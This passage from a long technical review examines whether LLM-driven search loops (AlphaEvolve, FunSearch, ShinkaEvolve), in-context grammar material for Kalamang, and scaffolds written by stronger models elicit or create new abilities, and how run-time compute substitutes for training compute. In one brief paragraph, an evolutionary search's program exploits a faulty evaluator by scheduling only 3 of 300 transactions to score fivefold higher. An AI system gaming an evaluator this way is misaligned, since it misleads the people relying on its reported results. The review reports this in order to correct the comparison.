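|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing, 26 circles | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both counts include two problems on which all three methods tied. Sequential sampling also beat the pre-AlphaEvolve record on four problems. The Gemini 2.5 models' training data ended in January 2025, months before Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve's answers, so the models could not have copied them.

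The kissing number is an exception. Both simple methods found arrangements of 438 balls, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593 or the older 592. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. Its programs also start from the best construction found so far, while the simple methods pass on at most the earlier programs and their scores. That could matter a lot when a good arrangement takes a long series of small improvements. But the result is not evidence for evolution at the smaller budget, because ShinkaEvolve reached only 402.

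The counts of four and six are rough. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because the experiments were expensive, and its results vary from run to run. ShinkaEvolve also sent some of its requests to cheaper Gemini models, while the simple methods always used the strongest one.

The pattern extends beyond mathematics. On ten optimisation tasks from programming contests, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six, while independent sampling did so on only two. First attempts at these competitions almost always crashed, so the researchers had to add a step that sent programs back to the model for debugging until they ran. The competitions therefore required feedback from running the code, but not the rest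 of the search loop.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

Researchers often compare methods by giving each the same number of programs. But an evolutionary loop puts earlier programs into its prompts, which grow as the search continues, so each new program takes more tokens. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using logs from 600 searches by three evolutionary systems on five tasks. A new program took about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in these searches and 4,000 to 6,000 with independent sampling. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolution nearly six times as many tokens on average.

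With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In another, it was about 1% behind, a difference too small to show which method was better. In the remaining three, all on a Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23% to 28%.

Gideoni and colleagues also found that independent sampling did poorly on their Heilbronn problem, but sequential sampling matched AlphaEvolve's result. Revising earlier programs seems to help with this kind of problem, even when the software picks the programs to revise at random.

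Evolution's largest apparent advantage came from a faulty evaluator. In a task to schedule database transactions, one program scored five times as well as independent sampling by scheduling only three of the 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues credited only programs that scheduled all 300, the advantage fell to 2%.

The remaining margins may understate what evolution can do in a long search. Oved and colleagues had a limited number of independent samples, so they could compare the methods over only about the first fifth of the evolutionary logs. By then, independent sampling had almost stopped improving, while the evolutionary searches were still getting better. The last doubling of independent samples added nothing on circle packing and at most 3.6% on any task. AlphaEvolve's lead on the kissing number could come from searching long after independent sampling would have stalled.

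### The developers' own tests

Tests of FunSearch were more favourable to evolution. Its developers, Romera-Paredes and colleagues, removed one part of the system at a time and looked for a particular admissible set, a recipe for building large cap sets that has 3,003 members when complete. The full system found a complete set in two of five runs. The version without evolution, which only ever used the initial prompt, found none in five. A version with a single population of programs also found none, as did one without the skeleton, in which the model had to write code that put all the candidates in order. A version that showed the model one earlier program instead of two succeeded in one of five runs.

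The full system succeeded twice and the version without evolution never did, but this is weak evidence that evolution helps. If the two versions were equally good and two of their ten combined runs succeeded, both successes would come from the full system two times in nine. The average set sizes are more informative, and they fell most when the researchers removed the skeleton or evolution.

Small tests are even less useful for rare discoveries. Only four of 140 FunSearch runs on the eight-dimensional cap set problem found the record set of 512 points. At that rate, someone making five runs would miss it about 87% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the version of FunSearch they tested could not find it.

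Novikov and colleagues ran similar tests of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, with three runs per setting. In one version, they repeatedly gave the model the initial program instead of the improved ones. In others, they left background information out of the prompt or let AlphaEvolve change only one part of the code. Each change made the results significantly worse. The objection about unequal numbers of tokens is weaker here because these tests compare versions by share of the computing budget.

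The conflict with the studies of simple methods may come partly from the choice of problems. Novikov and colleagues tested evolution on kissing numbers, where simple methods do badly, while evolution had little advantage on four of the five tasks that Oved and colleagues used. The model may matter too, since Oved and colleagues found that the size of evolution's advantage depends on it. FunSearch used a much older model than the later studies did, and if a newer model can write a good program in one attempt, it has less to gain from revising earlier ones.

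### What the edits change

A search's score can rise through very different kinds of progress. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 searches by four systems, with five models and 16 tasks, and examined the edits. In a typical search, about 30% of the lines of code added to a program were identical to lines deleted earlier from one of the program's ancestors. This share grew during almost every search.

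The most common type of edit adjusted a number in the program, such as a step size, but some other types were more likely to help. The odds of raising the score were about 1.5 times as high for changes to a program's overall structure as for other edits, and about 3.6 times as high for edits that brought in an outside software library. A language model classified the edits, and its labels agreed well with those of human checkers on a sample, though less well for edits involving libraries.

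The researchers then took programs from the middle of mathematical searches and tuned the numbers in them with a standard method that tried only 24 settings. For 13 of the 15 programs they compared, the tuned version matched or beat the best program from the entire search. In one Heilbronn search, 100 rounds of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. An ordinary optimiser could therefore have done much of the model's work late in these searches at least as well.

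The winning programs were also only a few edits away from the starting program. In mathematics, the typical winner was six edits away after 100 rounds of search. If those edits were separate steps that the model rarely got right, independent sampling would have almost no chance of producing all six at once, as in the earlier example of a program with five parts. But independent sampling came close to evolution on most of the tasks that Oved and colleagues studied. The improvements probably depend on each other, or many different programs do nearly as well, so the model can often reach a good program without going through each step.

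Pelleriti and colleagues found some evidence that many programs do nearly as well. They took 36 moments when a search reached a new best score and sent the model the prompt from each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. The prompt made a fairly good program likely, and the search made enough attempts to get a better one by luck.

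### Replacing the model

To find out how much FunSearch depended on its language model, Codey, Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced it with software that randomly added operations to the priority function, deleted them or changed their inputs. They adjusted the rules for these changes so that the software could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, an advantage Codey did not have.

The search was much faster with the language model than with random changes. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024) reports figures, obtained from one of FunSearch's developers, for its best run on the same admissible set. The starting program fell 1,161 short of a complete set. After 840 requests to the model, the shortfall was 468, and after about 1.7 million it was zero. Random changes needed more than a million programs to reduce the shortfall to 800, and no random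 run got it below 240, even after more than 50 million programs.

Random changes still closed up to about four-fifths of the original gap, more than Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected. The skeleton, the evaluator and the rule for keeping good programs can therefore make a lot of progress without a language model. The model contributed more than the last fifth, though, since it also closed the earlier part of the gap with far fewer programs than random changes did.

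Davis objects that the model's role in FunSearch was mathematically shallow. By his account, nobody told it what problem it was working on, and it only had to write another function similar to the two in its prompt. He points out that a model with superhuman mathematical ability could not have used that ability in Codey's place. This is a good argument against treating FunSearch's records as evidence of mathematical understanding. It doesn't show that the model was unimportant, because writing a sensible variation on a program is also an ability, and random changes were a poor substitute for it.

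Romera-Paredes and colleagues found a much better substitute in StarCoder, a freely available coding model with 15 billion weights. It did not find the complete set in five runs, but its partial sets were large enough to improve on the bound known before FunSearch. This suggests that FunSearch did not depend on an ability unique to Codey.

AlphaEvolve depends more on a strong model. Its prompts can describe the problem, and its results got worse when Novikov and colleagues used only a small model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* compares a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly simple problem about how much a function overlaps its mirror image, the cheaper model needed about twice as many requests. Using the cheaper model was still the least expensive way to beat the published bound, costing a few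 dollars in total.

However, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate Nikodym sets, so the loop and evaluator did not make up for its weakness on this harder problem. Some searches still did better when they occasionally used a cheaper model than when they used the strongest one for every request. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model adds variety because it may propose quite different approaches.

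Romera-Paredes and colleagues also compared FunSearch with a leading conventional solver, which looks for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. They ran 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each. The solver completed only the smallest of five admissible sets on its own, and three when given extra restrictions that mathematicians had devised. FunSearch completed four, and all five when it used the symmetry found in its earlier programs.

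This is strong evidence that searching through programs worked better than searching for these sets directly. It doesn't show how much the language model contributed, because FunSearch also had a skeleton and described the answer differently. Conventional methods may do better on other problems, as Kaporin's apparent success with 4×4 matrices suggests.

### Formulations, hints and scores

A better description of a problem can help more than a better search. One of the nine problems that Gideoni and colleagues studied concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each must stay non-negative beyond some distance from zero, and the aim is to minimize the product of the two distances. AlphaEvolve had reduced the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods they tested also reached 0.3521.

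These searches built the function by adding four standard curves, so they only had to choose how much of each to include. The researchers then allowed eight curves and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. For all three methods, the change in formulation produced an improvement roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

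The original four curves set a limit that no amount of searching could remove. People chose the formulation in both cases, and the search systems in this experiment could not change it because they could edit the candidate programs but not the evaluator or the form of the answer. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model could suggest a better formulation.

Hints can also make one system look better than another. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes expert suggestions about where to put large and small circles and which optimisation software to use. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known arrangement in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plainer prompt. The expert prompt made both simple methods perform worse, perhaps because it was designed around the mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

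In one case, the hint was only that a better answer existed. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a two-dimensional grid with q² points, where q is the square of a prime number. Without a hint, it found sets that left out a number of points roughly proportional to q log q. When the researchers told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, it immediately found sets with that growth rate, and eventually found several that matched the known construction. For q = 10,201, the grid has about 104 million points. Ignoring constant factors, the sets would leave out about 94,000 points without the hint and about a million with it.

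The hint did not describe the construction, so the models must have supplied most of the details. This looks like elicitation, much as a student may find a proof after a teacher says that one exists. But whoever gave the hint had to know that the better answer was possible. For an unsolved problem, a user who guesses a target might direct the search toward an answer that does not exist.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better with an expert on the problem than with someone else. They don't measure how much of the improvement came from prompts and how much from other choices, such as the scoring rule. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score that only counted touching pairs would give the search little guidance when many pairs nearly touch. A score that used the distances between cylinders led to faster and more successful searches.

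People can also contribute after a search. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed the symmetry behind the better cap set bound, and Davis gives him 99.99% of the credit for that symmetry. I think FunSearch deserves more. In a test where the researchers did not require symmetry, all three successful runs produced symmetric sets, although fewer than 1% of the possible complete sets have this symmetry. FunSearch was clearly more likely than chance to find symmetric sets, though this may be due to its bias toward short programs as much as to the model.

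A search can fail because its scores are unreliable. Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design scaffolds for a small OpenAI model taking the AIME mathematics exam. The systems tested each scaffold three times on 30 questions and often picked one that had scored well by chance. On the next year's exam, the chosen scaffolds all did worse than a simple majority vote. Running more tests on the most promising scaffolds helped independent sampling find one that did about as well as a vote over ten answers.

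### Training during the search

ThetaEvolve (2025) and TTT-Discover (2026) train the model while the search runs. Training can make a successful approach more likely in every later response without using any space in the prompt. It could also reduce the variety of responses if the model starts repeating an early success, as reinforcement learning seems to do in some experiments on mathematics problems.

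It is hard to say how much this training adds at equal cost. According to Gideoni and colleagues, the papers on both systems compare search methods under different prompts. Changing only the prompt raised ShinkaEvolve's successes from one in three to three in three, so a system that trains its model could score higher because of a better prompt.

A fair comparison would also have to count the computation used for training. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If a search trains on every token it generates, a frozen search with the same model could write about four times as many programs with the same computation. The extra programs may add little. In the experiments by Oved and colleagues, doubling the number of independent samples near the end of the budget barely improved the results on most tasks, so training would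 not have to help much to be worthwhile there.

A method that leaves the weights unchanged may still do better. In the title of a 2026 paper, Beck, Ogren and Kobren present their method, hill sampling, as better than repeated sampling, evolution and training. According to Oved and colleagues, the method repeatedly prompts the model to edit the best verified solution so far. They also note that the paper measures computing by elapsed time, which depends on how much hardware runs in parallel, instead of by tokens.

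FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave the model's weights unchanged, but their developers have not ruled out that training would help. Alhussein Fawzi, one of FunSearch's creators, told Davis in December 2023 that the team had not tried reinforcement learning on functions and that it would be an interesting next step. Novikov and colleagues mention a system that fine-tunes its model during evolution, but say that the value of this approach at AlphaEvolve's scale needs more investigation.

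### What the tests imply for the two views

The success of independent sampling is the best evidence here for the elicitation view. In independent sampling, the model writes each program without seeing any earlier attempts, so a search loop cannot have given it the ability to write them. On most of the tasks that Oved and colleagues tested, enough independent requests could produce programs nearly as good as the loop's. The weaker model's failure on the hardest Nikodym sets also suggests that the weights can limit a search, although a better loop or a larger budget might have changed that result.

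But the programs that independent sampling selects may do much of the searching themselves, as in AlphaEvolve's search mode. In the mathematical tests by Gideoni and colleagues, each program could run for up to five minutes. The model may already have been able to write a good optimisation program, but the numbers in the final answer came from running it. This fits the creation view better, because the model could not have reliably produced those numbers token by token.

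The Heilbronn results support the creation view more directly, because revising earlier programs brought a clear gain over independent sampling even at equal cost. The kissing number may be a stronger case, but AlphaEvolve's larger budget and expert advice make it harder to interpret. For most of the other problems, the evidence for creation comes much more from what people and ordinary software added to the model than from evolution. Changing from four curves to eight improved every method's result without changing the model, so a test of what a system can do may become outdated as soon as someone finds a better way to state the problem.

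## Experiments that supply information missing from training

A prompt can supply facts that a model could not have produced however often it was sampled, such as the vocabulary of a language that hardly appears in any training data. If a frozen model can do something new when given those facts, that is some of the best evidence that methods like prompting can create abilities. This holds only if the model learned something new from the prompt, and examples in a prompt often only cue a task the model learned in training.

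### Recognising a task and learning one

Suppose a prompt contains eight film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a ninth review without a label. A model that labels the ninth correctly may have worked out the rule from the eight pairs. It may also have noticed only that the prompt contains film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", which is enough to identify a very common kind of task. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the first process task learning and the second task recognition. If a model relies on recognition alone, it makes no difference which label goes with which review:

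$$p\big(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)=p\big(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\}\big).$$

Here x is the new review, y is a possible label for it, and x_i and y_i are the example reviews and their labels. On the left, the model's input contains the matched pairs, and on the right it contains only a list of reviews and a separate list of labels.

Pan and colleagues separated the two processes by changing the labels in 16 sets of classification tasks. The first version of each prompt had the correct labels. The second had random labels, so a model could only recognise the task. The third consistently replaced each correct label with a meaningless symbol, such as 0 or 1, and gave no instructions. The researchers reassigned the symbols for every prompt because models tend to associate 0 with "negative".

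With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about ten percentage points after eight examples. Larger models and longer prompts barely improved on this. With symbols, small models did poorly regardless of the number of examples, while large models improved with more examples. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with symbols as with the correct ordinary labels.

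The large models had therefore learned what the symbols meant in that prompt, which they could not have learned in training. The examples had to supply only one bit of information, because two symbols can stand for "positive" and "negative" in only two ways, and the models could already distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. On harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, larger models improved much less with symbols. Pan and colleagues concede that even what they call task learning could be an advanced kind of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern to a concept from training.

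Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models use examples less well when the competition is stronger.

### Translating from one grammar book

Learning a whole language is a much harder test. Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, has "virtually no web presence", according to *Cartridges* (2025). In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues used it for a test called Machine Translation from One Book. They put a linguist's grammar of Kalamang into a model's prompt and asked the model to translate between it and English. Their results suggested that a language model could learn to translate from a grammar book.

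The Kalamang word for "dog" is *bal* and the word for "fish" is *sor*, and a model could not work out either by reasoning alone. If it guessed six such words by picking three letters for each from a 20-letter alphabet, it would get all six right about once in 10²³ attempts. Nobody could pick out the correct attempt without already knowing some Kalamang.

The 500-page grammar book contains a linguist's explanations and over a thousand example sentences with English translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two to find out which helped. The table gives their results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

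| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's example sentences and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A few example sentences for each word to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

A program that replaced each word with its closest dictionary entry scored about 18 in both directions. Gemini scored lower than this without the book and almost twice as high with it, so it was doing more than looking words up.

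Nearly all of the benefit came from the book's example sentences. For translation into English, they worked as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but its lead fell to 0.7 when the researchers laid out each sentence clearly with a word-by-word gloss. Aycock and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to vocabulary, because the scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. This correlation covers a limited number of prompts, so it can't prove that the book's explanations were useless. But the explanations make up four-fifths of the book, and a few well-chosen sentences produced better translations into Kalamang than the whole book did, with less than 1% of the text.

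The extra reading could also make translation worse. Guarani was probably in Gemini's training data, and adding a whole grammar book lowered the English-to-Guarani translation score from 26.6 to 22.2. Adding only the book's explanations lowered it to 19.3.

Gemini did make some use of grammar on tasks directly about grammar. One task was to label each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or grammatical role. Gemini got 21.0% of the parts right with the explanations, 45.4% with the example sentences, and 46.1% with the sentences plus a list of the language's main features, such as its word order. The list also helped it tell real sentences from scrambled ones. Linguists had compiled the list, so Gemini did not have to extract those rules from the prose.

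Aycock and colleagues also compared putting the material in the prompt with training on it. They fine-tuned NLLB, a small translation model, on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt, but only 28.6 when translating into English. Fine-tuning Gemini on the sentences worked much worse than putting them in its prompt. If NLLB gained an ability from these sentences, there is little reason to deny that Gemini did too, except that Gemini loses it when the book is removed from the prompt.

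The ability was modest, since the test had 100 short and fairly easy sentences. The test is also getting harder to trust, because the grammar book is free to download and newer models may have read it in training. *SIEVE* (2026), which still uses the Kalamang test, prints no example questions to keep them from leaking. Comparing each model's scores with and without the book partly guards against this problem.

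Invented languages avoid that problem more completely. Marmonier and colleagues found in 2025 that models have a measurable ability to learn invented languages from descriptions of their grammar but struggle to generalise complex features, according to *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026). In the same year, Pei and colleagues found that dictionaries helped models translate Manchu, while grammar made no noticeable difference. These results fit the Kalamang ones fairly well. Current models can pick up words and patterns from a prompt, but they are much less reliable at applying a rule they have only read about.

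### Literature research inside a search loop

Search loops can bring in outside information too. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepEvolve, a system that consults the scientific literature before it edits a program. One model plans the web searches, a second summarises the results, and a third proposes several ideas and chooses one. A coding model then adds the idea to the program, and another model fixes crashes. The rest of the loop resembles AlphaEvolve's, except that the scores also guide the next round of research.

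DeepEvolve improved the starting program on all nine tasks that Liu and colleagues tried, but they measured the effect of the literature research on only two of those tasks. Higher scores are better in both rows.

| Task | Starting program | Search without literature research | Search with literature research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting properties of drug molecules | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 |
| Packing 26 to 32 circles into a square | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 |

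Without literature, the search achieved about 90% of the total improvement on circle packing but only about a quarter on the molecule task. The starting program for circle packing was easy to beat because it was designed for exactly 26 circles and often produced invalid arrangements for other numbers.

These figures don't show that the retrieved information caused the improvement. The research stage also adds planning, comparing several ideas and many more requests to models, any of which might help even without web access. A fairer test would keep those steps, switch off the searches and repeat each run several times.

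The retrieved ideas may not have been new to the models. The best molecule program used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar descriptions to two altered versions of the same item. This standard technique was very probably in the models' training data, so the search may have prompted them to use it when it was useful. In circle packing, the web search could have returned other people's methods for the same problem.

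Some of the borrowed ideas never ran. In their notes on the nine searches, Liu and colleagues point out that a measure of spelling errors in one program was only a placeholder, and that a new way of solving an equation was in the code but never used. A program can therefore score better after a literature search for reasons unrelated to the literature.

### A scaffold written by a stronger model

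In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the missing information comes from the stronger model, the builder, which writes the scaffold after receiving 195 sample questions with their answers. The researchers then test the scaffold with the weaker model, the target, on 3,900 questions from four collections. The questions are about theory of mind, the ability to work out what people know, believe and want. For example, a story may describe someone moving an apple while Anna is out of the room, and then ask where Anna will look for it.

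The study covers 72 runs, 57 of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as the target. That model averaged 48.8% across the four collections by itself and 76.3% with a scaffold. Every scaffold helped. The best one, made by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%, compared with the 61.9% that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without one. That scaffold corrected 1,717 of the target's mistakes and turned 105 right answers wrong.

Some of these mistakes look like failures to show an existing ability. On one set of two-option questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was probably misreading the questions or giving answers in the wrong form. All 57 scaffolds enforced a fixed answer format, and most had special rules for negatively worded questions, such as those asking for the least likely option.

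Other scaffolds did not rely on the target model's reasoning. In one collection, nearly every question depends on whether a character saw something change. GPT-5.4-mini scored 50.3% on these two-option questions, about the same as guessing. Builders often replaced GPT-5.4-mini on this collection with ordinary code that searched the text for the relevant clue, and the scaffolds GPT-5.5 built answered every question correctly.

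Across the runs where the researchers could trace each answer, accuracy was higher when code or fixed rules answered more of the questions (correlation 0.72). The best scaffold had 1,288 lines of code and left only about one question in seven to the target. A scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9% by answering every question without the target, GPT-5.4-mini, which therefore gained no ability in that run.

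*AI4AI at Test-Time* nevertheless suggests that scaffolding mainly recovers "latent competence" in the target. Its evidence is that scaffolds helped most where the target made the most mistakes. But the same pattern would appear if the target contributed nothing. A program that scores 87.9% by itself will appear to add 39 points to GPT-5.4-mini and only 12 to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the study's other target, because Gemini starts at 76.1%.

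The runs in which GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffold are better evidence of latent ability. It reached 70.6% in one coding environment and 65.6% in another, so it could write a program for many questions it got wrong when asked directly. Apart from the 195 answers and the scores from its trial runs, all the ideas came from its own weights. Other builders averaged 75.4% and 80.2% in the same two environments, and the extra improvement came from abilities those builders' own training had given them.

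The scaffolds were weakest where builders could not easily reduce the reasoning to rules. With the eight strongest scaffolds, accuracy fell from 99.9% on plain questions of fact to 70.0% on questions with four levels of belief (what one character thinks another thinks, and so on). It was as low as 68% on some questions about a person's goal. Scaffolds could also make a good model perform worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse on at least one collection with each of the five builders tested with it.

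Whether the weaker model gained an ability depends on how much of the task the scaffold left to it. Someone who fills in a tax form correctly relies on the accountant who designed it, but still has to understand the boxes. Similarly, GPT-5.4-mini still has to understand the information it is given when a scaffold lists who saw what and asks it a narrow question. When code supplies the whole answer, the model has nothing left to work out. The system can answer the questions in both cases, and can do so many times with little extra compute because the builder has to write the scaffold only once. The training that went into this system includes the builder's as well as the target's.

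### Whether training supplied the skill of using new information

People who hold the elicitation view can reply that a model learns from a grammar book only because training taught it how to use one. Pan and colleagues' results support this, because extra examples did not help the small models they tested learn new labels. Šnajdr and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training models to use language materials and then giving them materials for other languages.

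Researchers trained a Qwen model with four billion weights to translate into and out of 11 languages with few written resources. Each prompt included dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar. They trained one version with reinforcement learning, rewarding translations that resembled the reference translation, and another with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct translations. They then tested both versions on five languages not included in this training, among them Kalamang, with the same kinds of material in the prompt.

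On a scale from 0 to 100, the original model averaged 18 on these languages, the fine-tuned model 9 and the reinforcement-trained model 27. Reinforcement learning raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26 to 35, although the model saw no Kalamang sentences in training. Fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning only on the varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland. On the varieties in its training data, the fine-tuned model scored 60 and the reinforcement-trained model 52. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model particular languages, while reinforcement learning seems to have taught it more about using the information in the prompt.

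Part of the improvement may have come from the Qwen model learning how to present an answer. It had no earlier training in following instructions, and it received no reward when the software couldn't find a final translation in its response. Pretraining may also have included some Guarani and Wolof, two of the other test languages, so the Kalamang result is the least likely to reflect earlier exposure to the language.

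The reply is therefore right that training can supply the skill of using new information. But someone who could learn Kalamang from a book does not yet know Kalamang, and neither does a model that has never seen the book. If training supplied only the general skill, the ability to translate Kalamang was not in the weights, except in the very weak sense that the model has some chance of producing any text. The reply also implies that a frozen model's capability ceiling can rise when someone publishes a useful document, even if the computing budget stays the same.

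The weights still limit how much a model gets from the text in its context. Gemini 1.5 Flash made little use of 81,300 tokens of grammatical explanation, and a better-trained model might get much more from the same text. Testing a frozen model without the relevant documents is therefore a poor guide to what it can do with them, which matters for any proposal to restrict dangerous data.

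## How far run-time effort replaces training compute

Better prompts, search loops and larger training runs can all raise a model's score, but a ten-point gain on an easy test may mean much less than the same gain on a hard one. Davidson and colleagues therefore measure improvements in training compute, the amount of arithmetic in a training run. They ask how much larger the training run would have to be to raise the score by the same amount without the new method.

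### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Suppose a model trained with 10²³ FLOP solves 40% of a set of problems, or 52% if the prompt tells it to reason in steps. If a similar model would need 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training to solve 52% without that instruction, the instruction has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. In general, the gain is the training compute an unaided model would need for the same score, divided by the aided model's training compute.

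Usually nobody has trained a model with exactly the right amount of compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain from models that do exist. In one case, about 200 times as much training compute raised a mathematics score from 52% to 72%, while a better way of training the model that checks the answers added 8 points. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, those 8 points are worth a factor of

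$$200^{8/20}\approx 8.$$

The survey dates from 2023 and covers models much weaker than today's. Most methods had a gain above 5 and some had a gain above 20, though Davidson and colleagues summarise the range as 5 to 20. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Method | Does it change weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason in steps | No | Over 9 on several tests | Up to 10 times |
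| Putting solved examples in the prompt | No | About 2 to over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | No | Over 10 in programming | About 80 times |
| Making 1,000 times as many attempts at programming problems | No | Over 100 | 1,000 times |
| Toolformer, a model that calls a calculator and other tools | Yes | None to over 20 | About the same |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | Only in the checker | Over 26 in mathematics | About 200 times |
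| InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions | Yes | None to over 3,900 | About the same |

Some of these methods change weights because the models of the time needed extra training to use the added help. Toolformer's extra training, on examples of calling tools, took about 0.1% of the computation in its original training, and InstructGPT's took about 0.3%. Because this training changes the weights, its gains don't show what a frozen model can do. The four methods that leave the weights unchanged still produce large gains on some tests.

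The individual estimates are rough. The figure for step-by-step reasoning comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size, so extra training compute looked less useful than it should have and the prompt looked more valuable. Davidson and colleagues found much smaller gains with newer models. A high gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, their formula gives a gain of 1.2 million on a set of mathematics problems, but they doubt the formula describes such cases properly.

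The measure doesn't work when no unaided model can do the task. A model without a connection to laboratory equipment can't synthesise a chemical, however long it is trained, so there is no C′ to put in the formula. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no estimate for many scaffolds. Translating Kalamang from a grammar book raises the same difficulty, because more training on text that contains no Kalamang would not teach a model its words. The measure thus leaves out the clearest cases of a frozen model gaining an ability from outside.

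### Exchanging training for inference

A method with a high compute-equivalent gain may also need a lot of compute each time it is used. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how much extra inference compute makes up for a smaller training run. They count in orders of magnitude, so one means a factor of ten and two means a factor of a hundred.

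For most language tasks, they expected that a model with ten times less training compute could perform as well if it used 10 to 100 times more inference compute. For tasks that divide into easier steps, they thought 100 to 1,000 times more inference could make up for 100 times less training. Inference could replace the most training on tasks whose solutions can be checked easily and reliably, such as programs with tests and formal proofs, where 100,000 to a million times more inference might make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training.

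They have little confidence in the last estimate. It comes from programming results for AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system, and assumes that a trend continues over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics test, extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

Relatively well-controlled evidence comes from experiments on the board game Hex with AlphaZero agents, which combine a trained network with a search through possible moves. A longer search uses more inference but doesn't change the network's weights. Weak agents needed about 40 times more inference to make up for ten times less training, while strong agents needed about 13 times more to make up for 40 times less. Close to perfect play, inference and training could no longer replace each other, because an agent needed both a well-trained network and a long search.

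A graph can show these trade-offs, with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis. A line through all the combinations that reach the same score is roughly L-shaped. Near the corner, more of one kind of compute can replace some of the other. Far up the vertical part, extra inference no longer allows a smaller training run, and far along the horizontal part, extra training no longer reduces the inference needed. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the trade-off to span one or two orders of magnitude in each direction for most single techniques, and two or three for combinations of techniques.

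Multiplying a model's training compute by a given factor adds far more arithmetic than multiplying the compute it uses on one answer by the same factor. The original GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train but only about 3 × 10¹¹ to produce a token. It could have made a million attempts at one problem, each 10,000 tokens long, with about 1% of the computation used in its training. A laboratory with one important problem can use that much computation on it, but a company that answers millions of questions a day has to use far less on each.

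Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a rule that counts each order of magnitude of extra inference compute as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference compute would then perform as if it had been trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. This estimate holds only if the model benefits from the full 10,000-fold increase. Ord warns that many techniques stop helping before that point, although researchers keep finding ways to make use of more computation.

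### A newer estimate

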